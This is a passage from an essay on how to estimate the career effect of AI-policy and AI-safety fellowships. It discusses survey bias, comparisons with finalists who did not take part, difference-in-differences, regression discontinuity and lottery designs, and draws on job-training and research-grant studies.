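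This argument shows that MATS was the best option its fellows had at the time, but not what they would have been doing a year later. If they would soon have found a job in the field anyway, MATS gave them a faster start, which matters more if, as Kidd believes, AI will match human abilities within a few years. MATS's 2024 survey has some evidence on speed. Ten percent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent said by one to six months.

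Kidd also cited Marius Hobbhahn, who said that his organization, Apollo Research, would not exist without MATS. A founder's account of one decision is more convincing than a ticked survey box, because a founder can say when the idea came and who joined. Hobbhahn gave a fuller account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay from the team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, that funds training and outreach. He also credits personal grants, people in the San Francisco Bay Area who urged him to try, and the donors who supplied the starting capital. All of these may have been necessary, in which case several donors and programs can each truthfully say that Apollo would not exist without them.

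### Asking the people who succeeded

Open Philanthropy ran two large surveys of this kind, in 2020 and 2023, to evaluate its own grants. It asked people across many organizations what had shaped their careers.

Open Philanthropy invited people to the 2020 survey by name. Advisors in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity recommended people whose careers they thought especially valuable, and Open Philanthropy's staff made the final choice. Some advisors worked at organizations that respondents later rated, according to the methodology post on the EA Forum. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, and each received $200 for what was probably about three hours of work.

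Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to list anything since their teens that had raised their expected impact above that of peers such as siblings or classmates with similar abilities, and then to choose the four most important items. Respondents next rated 34 organizations, books and discussion groups on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". The analysts gave a slight help 1 point, a help 3 and a big help 10, with matching negative scores for hindrances.

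Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw the list of influences and 13th or 15th when they did not. Its staff advised readers to mostly ignore the high rank because Open Philanthropy ran the survey, could see who had written what, and may have received credit for organizations it funded. They also suspected that people who see an organization's name sometimes answer whether they like it instead of whether it helped them. About a fifth of a sample of 50 respondents picked a top influence from the list over one they had earlier put among their four most important factors. A fellowship that asks its own alumni how much it helped them also prompts them with its name.

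The 2023 survey again let respondents name anything as a top-four influence, including a partner or their own curiosity. Of 329 people, 60 percent named at least one program or organization that Open Philanthropy's team was funding. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Only six people named MATS, but the answers mostly described influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* cites these results as evidence that such programs have large and predictable effects on careers. It also says that Open Philanthropy found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do this kind of work, and may have primed them to think of programs it funded.

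The main problem, which better sourcing would not have solved, is that both surveys chose people largely because they had succeeded or looked likely to. Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 survey with Claire Zabel, wrote that it captured very little about people who started toward this work and then turned away. Suppose a workshop had 1,000 attendees, and 50 of them went on to good careers in AI safety because of it. Suppose another 60 had been planning such careers but gave up because the workshop put them off. Funders who survey only successful people would miss those 60, and so wouldn't learn that the workshop left the field with ten fewer people.

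Surveying successful people also can't show how much a program raises the chance of success. A quarter of the 2023 respondents credited a university group. To learn whether the groups raised the chance of entering the field, Open Philanthropy would need to know what share of similar graduates in other careers had belonged to one. If that was also a quarter, membership would not predict entry.

These surveys can still show which influences successful people mention most often. Before 2020, Open Philanthropy's staff had thought it plausible that a few efforts were over 100 times more impactful than the rest, but its survey answers suggested a flatter distribution. The open-ended questions also revealed no important influence that staff had failed to list.

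Funders sometimes interview fellows. Founders Pledge spoke to several current and former Horizon fellows for its recommendation, and all of them felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service and planned to continue in it. But a fellow who entered government a few months earlier because of Horizon could give the same answer as one who would otherwise have stayed at a software company. Fellows may also have had reason to answer favorably, since Horizon was paying the current ones and the interviewer advised donors.

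Unanimous answers from a few fellows are weaker evidence than they seem. If a fifth of all fellows thought the program had made no difference, there would still be a 26 percent chance (0.8^6) that six interviewees picked at random would all credit it. Interviews are more useful for learning how a program changes careers, for example by asking whether fellows had heard of congressional staff jobs before they applied.

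### Testing the answers against an experiment

Evaluations of job training can test whether participants are able to judge a program's effect on them. In the late 1980s, an evaluation of US Job Training Partnership Act programs for disadvantaged workers randomly assigned 20,601 applicants to a group that could take part or a control group that could not. The difference between the groups' later earnings is a sound estimate of the programs' average effect. About 18 months after assignment, interviewers asked people in the first group whether the training or other assistance had helped them get a job or perform better on the job.

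Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared these answers with the experimental results.

| Group | Said the program helped | Effect on earnings over 18 months | Effect on share with any job in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 63% | +$538 | +3 points |
| Women | 65% | +$751 | +3 points |
| Young men, 16–21 | 67% | −$777 | +1 point |
| Young women, 16–21 | 72% | −$45 | +4 points |

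Only the women's earnings gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. Young men gave the second-highest share of positive answers, although the program seems to have lowered their earnings. Smith and colleagues estimate that the program improved employment for at most a few percent of respondents, if it did not change who did better than whom, yet well over half said it had helped them.

Averages for four groups could miss a closer match between individuals' answers and their gains, so the economists estimated gains at a finer level in two ways. They used the experiment to predict each person's gain from characteristics such as schooling and work history. They also compared the earnings of participants and control group members at the same rank in their group's earnings distribution, assuming that people would keep the same rank with or without the program. Neither method showed a consistent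 relationship between answers and gains. With the second, positive answers were associated with larger gains among adult women and smaller gains among young people of both sexes.

The test is limited because the program's effects varied little with the characteristics the evaluators had recorded, which left the first method little variation to compare with the answers. Participants may also have had something else in mind when they answered, such as the quality of their jobs or their prospects after the survey. But the economists did find that people were more likely to say the program had helped them if they were earning more, and in many cases if their earnings had risen since before the program. The answers also varied with the kind of training. Participants seem to have judged the program's effect by their own success and by how substantial the training looked.

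If fellows judge the fellowship's effect by the jobs they have now, their self-reported counterfactuals will largely reflect the retention rate. A fellow with a good job at a federal agency would credit the fellowship, so a cohort with more such fellows would report a larger effect whether or not the program led to those jobs.

Policy fellows might be better judges of a program's effect on them than trainees were. Entering policy is a more definite event than earning a bit more, and some fellows know exactly which jobs they had applied for. But fellows usually know and like the staff who ask, and may need a reference from them.

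The wording of the question may matter as much as who answers it. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2012) later reported results from two more experiments. They again found no consistent relationship between participants' answers and the estimated gains in the National Supported Work Demonstration, which served people such as ex-convicts and long-term welfare recipients. They did find some evidence of one in Connecticut's Jobs First welfare program, where interviewers had asked people whether they agreed that a time limit on benefits had led them to go to work sooner than they otherwise would have. That question was about one outcome and made the comparison explicit. The economists cautioned that three programs are too few to settle why the results differed.

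### Better questions

Smith and colleagues propose two questions that participants answer with a number. In the simpler one, participants give the percent chance that they would be employed today if they had not taken part. In the other, they picture 100 similar people who were accepted into a program that then unexpectedly cancelled on them, and say how many would now be working at least 35 hours a week.

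A policy program could ask Ruth to estimate the chance, out of 100, that she would now hold a full-time job in a legislature, agency or think tank if it had cancelled her cohort. The average answer, including those of fellows who have left policy, is an estimate of B. Using a number also avoids having to interpret words like "possibly". Asking the same question about one, three and five years after the fellowship would help to distinguish lasting effects from cases where the program only helped fellows enter policy sooner.

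Even a precise question relies on fellows' memories, which can change to fit what they now believe. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Conway and Ross (1984) in which students took a study skills course that did not improve their skills. The students believed they had improved because they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Fellows who are grateful to a program for their careers may likewise forget how determined they were to work in policy before they joined.

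Before deciding whom to admit, a program should ask every applicant how likely they are to be working in policy in two years if they are turned down. Applicants will shade their answers if they think selectors will see them. Those applying to a program that looks for commitment will give high numbers, while those applying to one meant to change people's careers will give low ones. Someone outside the selection process should therefore collect the answers, and the program should promise applicants that selectors will not see them.

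The program should also ask fellows about specific alternatives. When MATS asked its summer 2023 scholars what they might have done without the program, 41 percent chose working at a tech company, 46 percent studying on their own, and 50 percent doing independent research. Scholars could choose several options, so these shares don't show how many would have ended up in the field. Asking for the single most likely alternative would fix that.

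Offers in hand are even better evidence because an evaluator can check them. If Ruth had a written offer from a Senate committee when she accepted her fellowship, her B for that year is close to 1. If she had only two pending applications, it's lower but not zero. Someone admitted to both Horizon and TechCongress would have been in policy if one of the programs hadn't existed, but perhaps not if neither had, so a donor to one program and a donor to all of them should enter different values of B for that person. Ruth can't say whether the committee would have hired the lawyer in her place, so an evaluator would have to ask the committee.

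Evaluators should ask rejected applicants the same questions at the same times, so they can compare the applicants' forecasts with what they went on to do. Suppose fellows and rejected finalists both put their chance of being in policy without the program at 60 percent on average, but only 40 percent of the finalists are there two years later. If fellows overestimate their chances by as much, B is nearer 40 percent than 60, and a program with 80 percent retention has an effect of about 40 points instead of 20. The auditor of the 17 programs also wanted to compare applicants on either side of the admission cutoff.

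Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey from a program that turned them down, but paying them could help. At the rate Open Philanthropy paid, $200 for three hours, a program could survey 50 of them for $10,000. That is a little over half of what a junior Horizon fellow earns in three months.

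## Comparing fellows with finalists who did not take part

A program that also tracks the careers of people it nearly admitted doesn't have to rely on fellows' guesses about what they would have done without the program. The finalists' careers give an estimate of B if the finalists are similar enough to the fellows.

### The raw gap and selection bias

As before, R is the share of fellows who work in policy in a given year, and B is the share who would have done so without the program. Let N be the share of a comparison group that works in policy in the same year. An evaluator can observe R − N, the raw gap. Subtracting B and adding it back gives

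R − N = (R − B) + (B − N)

R − B is the career effect averaged over the fellows, and B − N is selection bias. Economists call R − B the average treatment effect on the treated because it describes only the people who took part. Nobody can measure it directly, because it depends on what participants would have done if they had not taken part (Imbens and Xu 2024, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*).

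In Ruth's cohort, R is 80 percent and B is 50 percent, so 30 percentage points of the 70-point gap between fellows and other engineers are the program's effect and the other 40 are selection bias.

An evaluator who sees only the 70 can't tell how much of it is selection bias, but can choose a comparison group whose N is closer to B. Most engineers with Ruth's degree never wanted to work in policy. Finalists were interested enough to apply, and the program's staff judged them as good as the fellows or nearly so. They also looked for jobs in the same year as the fellows, so they faced the same elections and hiring freezes. If 45 of 100 finalists work in policy after three years, the raw gap is 35 points, of which only 5 are selection bias.

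Matching fellows to outsiders with similar résumés would not account for differences in their prior interest in policy. Another engineer may have Ruth's degree, employer and salary, but Ruth's résumé doesn't show that she spent her evenings writing comments on draft AI rules.

The program also affects finalists who did not take part, though. An interview may have encouraged some to work in policy. Rejection may have put others off policy altogether, which would lower N and make the program look more effective than it is. Some finalists also join a different fellowship. Comparing fellows with them measures what one program adds when the others exist, which is useful to a donor to that program but not to someone who funds all of them.

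### Difference-in-differences with numbers

Fellows and finalists may already differ before the program starts. Difference-in-differences corrects for this by subtracting the earlier gap from the later one. The shares below are invented.

| Share working in government | Year before the program | Year after the program | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 10% | 70% | +60 points |
| Finalists | 12% | 42% | +30 points |
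| Gap | −2 points | +28 points | +30 points |

The share of fellows working in government rose by 60 points, from 10 to 70 percent, but this overstates the program's effect because some fellows were already on their way into government. Finalists who did not take part had the same ambitions, and their share rose by 30 points. If the fellows' share would also have risen by 30 points without the program, it would have reached 40 percent. On that assumption, B is 40 percent and the effect is 70 − 40 = 30 points.

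The last row gives the same answer. The 28-point gap after the program slightly understates the effect because the finalists started 2 points ahead.

### The parallel-trends assumption

The calculation depends on the assumption that fellows' and finalists' shares would have changed by the same number of points without the program. Economists call this parallel trends. If F₀ and N₀ are the two groups' shares before the program, it says

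B − F₀ = N − N₀, or equivalently B − N = F₀ − N₀

In the second form, fellows and finalists may differ, but the selection bias after the program has to equal the gap between the two groups before it (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*).

The method also assumes that the program changes nothing before it begins. Suppose two of the 100 fellows turned down city government jobs in the spring because they had already accepted fellowships. Without the program, the fellows' starting share would have been 12 percent, not 10, and the estimate should be 28 points instead of 30. Measuring the starting share before applications open avoids this error.

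Evaluators can't check parallel trends directly, but they can look at earlier years. If fellows were 2 points behind finalists in each of the three years before the program, the assumption is more plausible. Evaluators can also run a placebo test, which repeats the whole calculation on two of those years as though the program had started between them. The estimated effect should be near zero.

Finding similar trends before the program doesn't prove that fellows and finalists would have followed similar trends without it. Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often have too little data to detect a difference in trends, and that reporting only results that pass can itself introduce bias. The test is also less useful for young fellows, because if most applicants were students a few years earlier, almost nobody in either group worked in government then. The gap between the groups would be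 near zero whether or not they were about to diverge.

How the program chose its fellows matters more than whether their earlier trends matched those of the other finalists. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) proves that parallel trends holds for every selection rule based on a given set of information only if the average change in outcomes without the program doesn't depend on that information. A program can favor people from Washington without violating parallel trends if they are 5 percentage points more likely to work in government every year. But if its interviewers favor people who are about to enter government anyway, parallel trends fails even if the earlier trends matched.

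Sometimes the gap between fellows and finalists was already changing before the program. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes extending that trend instead of assuming that the gap would have stayed at its last level. Suppose fellows were 4 points behind finalists, then 3, then 2 in the last year before a two-year program. If the trend had continued, they would have been 1 point ahead three years later, in the first year after the program. If they were actually 28 points ahead that year, the estimated effect falls from 28 + 2 = 30 points to 28 − 1 = 27.

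The estimate also depends on whether growth is compared in percentage points or in proportions. The finalists' share in the table grew by a factor of 3.5. If the fellows' share would have grown by the same factor without the program, it would have reached 35 percent, and the effect would be 35 percentage points. The two methods give the same estimate when both groups start from the same share, which is another reason to want a comparison group that resembles the fellows.

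### LaLonde's warning

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether comparisons without random assignment could reproduce the result of an experiment. He used the National Supported Work Demonstration, a job training program that had randomly assigned people to training or to a control group. According to Imbens and Xu, the experiment showed that training raised yearly earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men.

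LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and applied the standard methods of the time, including difference-in-differences. The estimates varied widely by method, and many were large and negative. Tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in choosing among the methods.

Later researchers have mostly worked with a subset of the men, for whom the data include an extra year of earnings. They compare the 185 trained men in this subset with about 16,000 others from the larger survey.

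| Method | Estimated effect on men's 1978 earnings |
|---|---|
| Experiment | +$1,794 |
| Raw gap with the survey men | −$8,497 |
| Difference-in-differences, 1975 to 1978 | +$3,621 |
| The same, adjusted for age, schooling and other traits | +$2,436 |

The raw gap would suggest that training greatly reduced these men's earnings. By the selection bias equation, the gap is the sum of a training effect of $1,794 and a selection bias of −$10,291, since the survey men were older, better educated and much more likely to have steady work.

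Difference-in-differences gets the sign right but gives about twice the true effect. The trained men had earned $12,118 less than the survey men in 1975. The method attributes to training all of the $3,621 by which this gap had narrowed by 1978, but about half of that narrowing would have happened anyway. Trainees often enter a program when their earnings are unusually low, and some recover without help. Ghanem and colleagues' placebo test on earnings in 1974 and 1975 did not reveal this problem, as it gave an estimate of $198, well within the range of chance.

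Ghanem and colleagues also show that this source of bias grows with the starting gap. If a share ρ of the gap would remain without the program, the bias is (ρ − 1) times the gap. For the trained men, with ρ at 0.7, this is −0.3 × −$12,118, or about $3,600, though a bias in the opposite direction partly offsets it in their data. For fellows who start 2 points behind finalists, the same ρ gives a bias of 0.6 points. Choosing a comparison group that starts close to the fellows therefore removes most of this bias, but interviewers may still be able to tell who is about to enter government.

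Later work on LaLonde's data shows why one success is not enough reason to trust a method. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba discarded the survey men who looked least like the trainees and came close to the experimental result. Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern methods to the same men and found that the methods largely agreed once they restricted the data to comparable people. With one survey, the estimates centered on the experimental figure. With the other, they were all negative although the experimental estimate was +$306, a difference that chance could explain in so small a sample. But when Imbens and Xu estimated the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began, every method gave a large negative number. The methods agreed because they all measured the same earnings gap between trainees and survey men, part of which was selection bias.

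Tests of this kind in other fields have also had mixed results. *Lurking Inferential Monsters?* (2019), a study of school programs, cites several reviews which found that estimates without random assignment sometimes matched those from trials but often differed substantially. According to a later review, some designs are less prone to bias.

Finalists are a much better comparison group than LaLonde's survey men, who had never applied for the training. Finalists applied to the same program in the same year as the fellows and may have reached the same turning point in their careers. Long histories from before the program also help. Imbens and Xu reanalyzed a study of Massachusetts lottery players that had six years of earnings from before the players won, and it easily passed its placebo tests.

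### Pooling cohorts that start in different years

A single cohort is usually too small to study, so evaluators pool several. For years the standard method was a single regression with a term for each person, a term for each calendar year and an indicator for whether the person had started the program. Roth and colleagues explain that this regression also compares later participants with earlier ones. Economists call these forbidden comparisons because the earlier participants' outcomes still include the program's effect.

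Suppose the program raises government employment by 30 points just after the fellowship, but the effect fades to 15 points three years later. While a new cohort gains 30 points, an older one loses 15. Using the older cohort as the comparison group gives 30 − (−15) = 45 points, 50% more than the true effect. If the effect grew over time, the regression estimate would be too low, and in extreme cases it can be negative even when everyone has benefited.

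Newer estimators avoid this. Callaway and Sant'Anna's, which Roth and colleagues describe in detail, takes each cohort and each year separately. It compares the cohort's change since the year before it started with the change among people who have not yet started or never will, then averages the results with weights the evaluator chooses. Another approach fits a model only to people and years without the program, predicts what participants would have done without it, and subtracts that prediction from what they did.

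The choice of estimator often makes little difference to the conclusion. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, reran 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers with both kinds of method. The sign changed in 12.0 to 14.9 percent of comparisons, and much of that was noise. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, found sign changes in 18.0 to 25.1 percent of comparisons. In both papers, the model-based method changed the sign less often in studies that included people who were never treated. A fellowship study with plenty of finalists has such people in every cohort.

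### The study of four US programs

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Sciepura, Wall and Linos, 2025, *Public Administration Review*) provides the best evidence on policy fellowships and is the source of the 30-point estimate mentioned earlier. It compares fellows with finalists who did not take part, covering 2,141 people from 17 cohorts of four US programs: Foster America (child welfare), Govern For America, the federal Presidential Management Fellows (PMF) Program for people with advanced degrees, and the Public Rights Project (civil rights).

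In a brief with the same title, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) followed these people by combining the programs' applicant records with career histories from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles. The histories cover ten years before the application and up to nine years after it, an average of about 14.5 years per person. Clay's count missed alumni who left the fellowship off their profiles. Starting from applicant records avoids that problem, but it doesn't help with people who have no public profile.

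Using staggered difference-in-differences, the researchers estimated that taking part raised the chance of working in government by 30 percentage points in the first year after the fellowship. They found no evidence that fellows were more likely to have a job of any kind or to be in graduate school. So the fellowships seem to have moved people into government who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

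The gap shrank over time but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the start of the fellowship. Since the fellowships last one or two years, that is about six or seven years after they end. Significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the effect in the eighth year could still be modest.

To estimate how many role-years a fellowship adds, an evaluator needs the effect in each year. If the effect of a two-year fellowship stayed at 30 percentage points for the six years afterward, it would add 1.8 years of government work per fellow over that period. If the effect fell steadily from 30 to 10 points, it would add 1.2 years. The fellowship itself adds two more years, minus any part of them that fellows would have spent in government anyway.

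The eighth-year estimate uses fewer people than the first-year estimate because it includes only cohorts that started at least eight years before the data end. If one program supplied most of the older cohorts, the late estimates mainly describe that program, and part of the decline could be a difference between programs instead of a fading effect.

Finalists who did not take part were 12 points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting or law, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector (at a software company or a bank, say). Some of them may still have worked on policy. For example, a law professor who spends half her time advising a state legislature is counted under academia. For a funder who cares about policy work in general, the 30-point gap may overstate the effect.

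### Why 57 percent is not a baseline

Linos and colleagues also report that 57 percent of the finalists worked in government at some point after the fellowship period. Treating this figure as B and subtracting it from a program's retention rate could be misleading, even if the result seems plausible. With Horizon's rate of over 90 percent, the estimated effect would be about 33 points, which is close to 30.

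The calculation is wrong because the 57 percent includes every finalist who held a government job at any time, even someone who spent one year at a city agency and eight at a bank. If those finalists averaged four of the nine years in government, only about 25 percent of all finalists would work there in a typical year. Subtracting 57 from an annual rate would then understate the program's effect by about 32 percentage points, before accounting for any other differences between the programs.

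If finalists are a fair comparison, the figure means that the program raised the share of fellows who worked in government at some point after the fellowship by at most 43 points, since that share can't exceed 100 percent. Most finalists eventually worked in government without a fellowship, so for many fellows the program may have changed when they entered and how long they stayed rather than whether they ever worked there.

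### Why some finalists did not become fellows

Finalists were not randomly assigned to become fellows. Depending on the program, Linos and colleagues define finalists as people who reached the last stage but either got no offer or did not find a placement. The likely bias differs between these two groups.

Where staff made the final choice, they probably preferred applicants who seemed committed to public service. Those applicants would have been more likely to enter government anyway, which would inflate the estimate. But this bias could explain all 30 points only if the chosen applicants were 30 points more likely than the other finalists to enter government without the program. That seems unlikely because both groups had passed every earlier stage, and a bias of 5 or 10 points is much easier to believe.

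PMF uses the word "finalist" differently, for someone who has passed the program's own selection and can then compete for posts in federal agencies. For the class of 2024, it chose 825 finalists from more than 7,000 applicants, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Fels Institute of Government. A finalist who never became a fellow may have been in a field where agencies weren't hiring that year, which would make her a very good comparison. Or several agencies may have interviewed her and preferred others, which is a reason to expect that she would struggle to get a government job by other routes too.

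Other finalists withdrew. Those who left for better-paid consulting work were less interested in government than the fellows, so comparing fellows with them overstates the program's effect. Comparing fellows with those who took permanent government jobs instead understates it. A program that records why each finalist didn't take part can exclude those who withdrew and see whether the estimate changes. It can get a better estimate if it also keeps its selection scores or draws lots among equally good finalists.

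### Staying at the same desk

Some of the programs let an agency hire a fellow directly when the fellowship ends, without the usual competition, which can be a large advantage. The average federal hire takes 98 days, more than twice as long as in the private sector, according to figures that Linos and colleagues cite. *Student trainee and paid internship programs have positive results*, a study of the US Forest Service, notes that federal agencies often find it easier to convert interns into permanent staff than to fill posts through open searches.

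Direct hiring doesn't bias the estimate, because a fellow who stays on got the job through the program. But if most of the 30 points come from fellows who stayed with their host agencies, we should expect a smaller effect from programs whose fellows must apply for ordinary jobs afterwards. The career histories could help settle this, since they show whether a former fellow stayed with the host agency or moved to another one. Linos and colleagues say that their study doesn't identify the mechanism. The study also doesn't show whether the agencies would have hired someone else for those jobs.

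In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos argued that the main barrier for young people is access rather than motivation, because government hiring is slow and confusing, while a fellowship offers one application and a clear timetable. The high share of finalists who eventually reached government fits this view, but it would also fit a simpler account in which fellows stay because the job they already have is the easiest one to keep.

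### Whether the result applies to AI policy fellows

The programs in the study mainly serve people early in their careers. Govern For America advertises starting base salaries of $45,000 to $75,000 on its *GFA Fellowship* page, well below what Horizon pays its standard fellows. AI policy fellows are therefore probably often older, and many could earn far more at a technology company.

This could push the effect in either direction. An engineer with a good salary is less likely than a new graduate to apply for a government job unprompted, so B may be low, which would give the program more room to make a difference. But she also has more reason to leave when the fellowship ends. If 50 percent of such fellows stay and 20 percent would have entered anyway, the effect is again 30 points. If only 35 percent stay, it is 15.

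A Canadian program that placed researchers in health organizations gives some idea of where specialists work afterward. According to *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows*, 37 percent of the 87 alumni whose jobs could be traced worked in academia and 29 percent in the public sector. The program can therefore have raised public-sector employment among these alumni by at most 29 percentage points. Some of the researchers may have helped health policy from a university, which these figures would not show.

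The route into a permanent job also differs. When funding from Horizon or TechCongress ends, a fellow who wants to stay in a federal agency may face the slow hiring process that the fellowship let her avoid. Finalists for AI programs can also enter policy work by other routes, such as rival fellowships and think tanks that want the same expertise. More of them may therefore get there without the program, which would lower its effect.

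The period also matters, because most of the careers in the study unfolded before the federal hiring freeze and layoffs of 2025, and the Trump administration has since ended the PMF program. Demand for people who understand AI has also grown, so a machine-learning engineer may find it easier to enter policy now than one did ten years ago, with or without a fellowship. I think 30 points is a reasonable starting guess for a program that recruits early-career people and can turn them into staff. The effect seems likely to be lower for mid-career AI specialists on outside salaries, though the evidence doesn't rule out a similar one.

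AI programs could compare their own fellows with finalists who did not take part. None of the 17 programs in the 2026 audit had published a comparison group, but they presumably know who their finalists were, and public profiles would show where most of them went on to work. The main obstacle is small sample size. With 35 fellows and 35 finalists, of whom roughly half work in policy, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 23 percentage points either way, so one cohort could barely distinguish a 30-point effect from none. Five cohorts of that size would reduce the margin to about 10 points, and several programs could reach that sooner by pooling their records.

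## Using admission cutoffs and lotteries

A comparison of fellows with finalists in four US programs could not rule out that staff had picked the finalists who were heading for government anyway. A program that kept its selection scores can reduce this problem by comparing the people it barely admitted with the people it barely rejected, a method economists call regression discontinuity. A program willing to draw lots among applicants it considers equally good can reduce it further.

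### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

*A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik, 2023) explains the idea with a blood pressure example. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug to everyone who measures 130 or more. A patient at 130 is much like one at 129, since a badly supported arm or nervousness could account for the difference. If many patients just above the cutoff get the drug and many just below it don't, a later difference in health between the two groups is probably due to the drug.

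For a fellowship, the measurement is the selection score. Suppose Ruth's program scored 90 finalists on a 100-point scale and admitted the top 35, the last of whom scored 74. The evaluator needs the reviewers' original scores, because staff often discuss borderline applicants before making offers, and any score changed during that discussion partly reflects the admission decision.

The evaluator then chooses a window around the cutoff, say the ten people just above 74 and the ten just below. A wider window includes more people, but they are less alike. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Swartzentruber and Kaizar, 2022) describes one way to choose. The evaluator starts with a wide window, tests whether people on the two sides differ in background, and narrows the window until the test finds no difference. With 20 people, the test will miss all but large differences, so passing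 it is only weak evidence that the two sides are similar.

Suppose eight of the ten people just above the cutoff work in policy two years later, compared with four of the ten just below, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the program had made no difference, the same 12 people would work in policy whichever side of the cutoff they landed on. Randomly splitting all 20 into two groups of ten would then put eight or more of those 12 in the upper group about 8 percent of the time, so even a gap this large could be luck.

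Score may also affect outcomes within the window. If each extra point raises the chance of a policy career by one percentage point, and the two groups' average scores are four points apart, then 4 of the 40 percentage points come from the difference in scores, not the program. With enough people, the evaluator can correct for this by fitting one line to the outcomes above the cutoff and another to those below, then measuring the gap between the lines at 74.

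Some admitted applicants decline, and people just below the cutoff take their places. Suppose 90 percent of applicants just above the cutoff take part and 20 percent of those just below do, and that 62 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the second later work in policy. A difference of 70 percentage points in participation produced a difference of 21 points in policy careers, so the effect of taking part is 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30 points. Evaluators call this a fuzzy design. The estimate applies only to people whose participation depended on which side of the cutoff they were on, and it assumes that their side of the cutoff affected their careers only through participation.

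The last cutoff in a selection process is the most useful one. Many more applicants sit near the cutoff for a first interview, but if only 5 percent of those who barely get an interview become fellows, the evaluator has to divide the difference in outcomes by 0.05, which multiplies the margin of error by 20.

The method fails if somebody can push favored applicants over the line. It is valid only if people cannot sort themselves precisely around the cutoff (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019, *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*). Where the pass mark is fixed in advance, counting the applicants just above and just below it can reveal tampering. If each of 20 applicants near the mark were equally likely to land on either side, a split at least as uneven as 15 above and five below would occur only about 4 percent of the time. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021)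 describes this count test, which works with few people and coarse scores. The test cannot detect tampering when a program admits a fixed number of applicants, such as the top 35, because the ranks on either side of the line are then equally full by construction. The evaluator then has to compare applicants' backgrounds and know who could change a score, and when.

### Near misses for research grants

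Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied the method to a Dutch program that gives €250,000 grants to scientists who recently finished a doctorate. Every winner had a higher score than every loser. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above it |
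|---|---|---|
| Applied for a midcareer grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a midcareer grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later funding, not counting the first grant. No other pair of neighboring ranks differed in this way, which suggests that the grant caused the jump, not small differences in ability. But publications and citations did not jump at the cutoff. A fellowship might likewise change people's careers without measurably changing how much they produce.

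Losers applied for midcareer grants less often than winners, which accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap in grants received, depending on how well the losers who didn't apply would have done. Rejection can discourage finalists for policy fellowships in the same way, and a cutoff study can't separate the benefit of admission from the harm of rejection.

The Dutch result is also larger than those found elsewhere. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) repeated the analysis with more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programs in four countries (*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*). Among all applicants, 26 percent of those with an early grant later won another, compared with 15 percent of those without one. Among applicants closest to the cutoff, the shares were 20 and 18 percent. Most of the raw gap was selection bias, and chance might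 explain the rest. Most of these programs had no exact cutoff, so the team had to estimate one.

RoRI's team also examined a contrary claim in *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), that scientists who narrowly missed a grant and persevered went on to publish work with more impact than the narrow winners. RoRI attributes this mainly to selection, because rejected scientists are more likely to reapply if their research has gone well. Similarly, applicants who narrowly miss a policy fellowship but reach a Senate committee without it are probably unusually able, so comparing their work with that of former fellows on the same committees would make the fellowship look worse than it is.

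### Near misses at a start-up accelerator

Start-Up Chile, a government program, is closer to a fellowship. It gives about 100 young companies at a time roughly $40,000 each and six months of shared office space. About a fifth of participants also get mentoring and introductions, which Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017) call schooling. Their paper, *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, studied 3,258 applicants, of whom 616 took part. Leatherbee sat on the program's advisory board.

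Three to five outside judges scored each application. No judge saw every application, and applicants didn't know who their judges were. The researchers found no sign of tampering, and companies on either side of the cutoff had similar backgrounds.

Participants were more likely than other applicants to raise money afterward, but this advantage disappeared near the cutoff. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee detected no effect of cash and office space alone on fundraising, growth or survival. This is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds, because ranking above the cutoff raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. Officials favored some lower-ranked companies, and some winners declined. Estimating the effect of taking part therefore requires dividing the difference in outcomes at the cutoff by 0.16, which makes the margin of error about six times as large.

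The test of schooling was sharper. Staff generally turned down companies that scored below 3.6 in a pitch competition, an informal cutoff that competitors didn't know about. Scoring above it raised the chance of schooling by about 52 percentage points. Schooling increased the probability of securing more funding by 21 percent and the average capital raised from about $37,000 to $112,000. However, only 59 of the 276 competitors got the schooling, and dropping a single company makes two of the main findings statistically insignificant.

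Placement programs also combine money with training and introductions. A program that offered some of these only to fellows above a certain score could estimate what each adds.

Start-Up Chile also shows how hard it is to follow people who were turned down. Only 9 percent of applicants answered the researchers' survey, while 72.4 percent of participants answered a later survey by the program. The researchers therefore collected outcomes for everyone from public sources such as LinkedIn and a database of company funding.

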